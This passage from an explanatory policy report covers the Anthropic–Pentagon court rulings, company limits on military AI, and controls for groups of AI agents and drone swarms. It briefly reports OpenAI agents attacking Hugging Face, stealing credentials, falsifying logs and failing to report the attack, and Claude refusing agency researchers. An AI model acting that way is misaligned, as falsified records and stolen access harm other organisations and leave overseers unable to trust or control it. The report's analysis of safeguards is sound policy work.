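| Failure to follow the required procedure | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Result | Anthropic won; the court blocked the designation and most of the wider ban | Anthropic lost; the designation stands |

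The Washington court split two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The majority pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and accepted the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. If Claude refused to cooperate during combat, soldiers could die. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought Claude's training alone could constrain operations, even though Anthropic can't access the model afterwards.

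Judge Rita Lin in California read much the same record differently. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession seriously weakens the Washington ruling's reasoning, because any company's training can make a model refuse. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

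On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that it could also exclude other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants.

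#### Whether companies should set limits

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract excerpts it published allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They bar using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The excerpts cite the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which has no general requirement for human control, so the restriction probably adds little. OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater".

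The best argument for company limits is that the developer knows how its model fails. A crane manufacturer can state the crane's maximum load, and an AI company can similarly say that its model isn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill. The Pentagon could test this argument by measuring the model's errors itself, and the argument would no longer hold if the errors became rare enough.

The case for a company limit on surveillance is different, because better software would make the surveillance more worrying. An elected legislature has a much better claim than a company to decide how much the government may know about its citizens. Anthropic in effect replies that the law has not caught up. Its refusal at least brought the question into public view.

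The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues instead that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars. It also argues that a supplier that can withhold or restrict vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. This is persuasive when the military depends on one supplier. It supports buying from several suppliers, or settling the terms before relying on any of them, but it hardly justifies banning contractors from all business with the company.

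Company limits are also easy to get around. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A ban on autonomous warfare also doesn't cover a system in which software proposes targets and officers approve them. Claude reportedly proposed targets before the war with Iran. The limit would have kept Claude from running an armed swarm without human control, but it largely didn't restrict the surveillance network that feeds targets to such a swarm.

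### Rules for groups of software agents

The Pentagon can at least decide which drones it links together. Agents from different companies already meet on the internet without any common owner. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, sort groups of agents by how much governance they share:

| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can act when something goes wrong |
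|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A company's agents process insurance claims | The company, which can stop them all |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | Agents trade in a shared marketplace | Each company for its own agents; the rest depends on the agreement |
| No central authority | Agents meet strangers' agents on the open internet | Nobody alone |

A group can move from the first row to the last without anyone deciding to move it. OpenAI governed all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but once the agents were on Hugging Face's servers, the two companies had no shared procedure for tracing or stopping them. The framework depends on people following the rules they have agreed to, so it fits accidents better than attacks.

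*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, which legislators first drafted in 2021, before AI agents were in wide use. The Act assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company's role is distinct. These assumptions can all fail when an agent picks up new tools and works with other companies' agents. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as decisions about education or justice, and the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

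The Act requires that a person be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this poorly suited to agents meant to work without people, and argue that occasional checks don't equip regulators to step in. Stopping one agent may not stop a group, as OpenAI found. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover an armed swarm.

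#### Identity, logs, limits and liability

*Identity.* Each agent would carry a credential naming the organisation responsible for it, and that organisation could cancel the credential. Other systems could then refuse unknown agents, and a victim would know whom to contact, unlike Hugging Face. Credentials only help if someone checks them, and agents can steal them, as OpenAI's agents did.

*Logging.* Records of what agents did let investigators find the first mistake, but agents must not be able to falsify them, as some of OpenAI's agents did. People can't read such records fast enough to intervene. One person spending ten seconds on each of the agents' 70,000 messages and files would need about 194 hours. So software has to pick out the records worth reading, and it may miss the same things the agents missed.

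*Spending and rate limits.* Gardhouse and colleagues describe a test at the Wall Street Journal in which Claude ran a vending machine, supervised by a second AI agent acting as "CEO". Claude lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A fixed spending cap is cruder than a supervising agent, but customers can't get around it by persuasion.

Limiting each agent separately isn't enough, because 1,000 agents with $50 each can spend $50,000 on one bad idea. Speed limits have the same problem. If each of 1,000 agents takes one action a second, and staff need 30 minutes to judge an alert, the group can take 1.8 million actions before anyone stops it. A cap of ten actions a second for the whole group would reduce that to 18,000, but it would also slow useful work, so companies have a reason to set the cap too high.

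*Liability*, a legal duty to pay for damage, gives companies a reason to adopt the other three. Liability is hard to assign when one company trained the model, another gave it tools, a third ran it, and the harm came from its exchanges with a fourth company's agents. One option is to let the victim claim the full amount from any company that contributed and leave the companies to divide the bill. That protects the victim but could make a small firm pay for damage done by a group of agents it barely influenced. Liability would do much less to restrain armies, because US law bars most claims for damage in combat.

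#### Simulated public input

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tried another way of writing rules for swarms. They used a language model to create personas meant to reflect the American population. An AI agent interviewed each persona and then argued for that persona's views in a group, while another agent drafted the policy. Over 1,000 such discussions, the proposals included human approval for high-stakes actions, penalties for agents that cause harm, and protection for agents that report wrongdoing, modelled on rules for human whistleblowers.

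The last idea addresses a real failure, since none of OpenAI's agents reported the attack on Hugging Face. But so few considered reporting it that developers would probably also have to train agents to do so. Penalties are harder to apply to software that an operator can copy or restart, unless the penalty takes away something the agent needs, such as access.

The discussions can't show what the public wants, because no real people took part and the personas were so easy to satisfy that every group agreed at the earliest possible moment. Anthis and colleagues then had the agents divide a fixed budget among AI safety priorities, which forced them to disagree. Across 5,947 of these discussions, personas got more of what they wanted when they told their agents to write longer messages or cooperate less. A company or lobby group could exploit this if a government used the method to write rules.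 In a separate test with 746 people, most preferred to take part themselves, though they liked having an agent speak for them better than giving their views to a single AI system.

### What each measure can and can't fix

Many of these measures would also apply to armed swarms, and two need more explanation. The first is an approval that expires. Suppose an officer approves attacks for ten minutes and jamming begins after four. An order to stop may never reach the drones, but their permission to attack still expires six minutes later. Expiry therefore works when recall fails, provided the software enforces the time limit and the drones can end their flight safely.

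The second is legislative oversight. A parliament can decide in advance which weapons the armed forces may buy, demand records of their use, and forbid their use against the country's own people, although it cannot supervise an attack that lasts minutes. Unlike a directive or a contract, a law stays in force when a defence secretary changes their mind.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Weak point |
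|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Software attacks something that no person chose | The officer may see the same wrong label as the drones and have only seconds to check it |
| Limits on area and time | Drones meet situations their commander did not foresee | Civilians can enter the area after launch; limits on each drone add up across a swarm |
| Expiry without renewed approval | A swarm that has lost contact keeps attacking | An enemy can end the attack by jamming the renewal; officers may renew out of habit |
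| Independent sensors | One wrong label in the shared picture misleads every drone | They add cost and weight, and smoke or a decoy may fool several kinds at once |
| Automatic pauses | Machines react to one another faster than people can step in, as in the 2010 market crash | Each side can pause only its own forces, and an enemy may learn to trigger the pause |
| Legislative oversight | A few people command a large force or quietly loosen its rules | It is slow, and legislators depend on what the military tells them |
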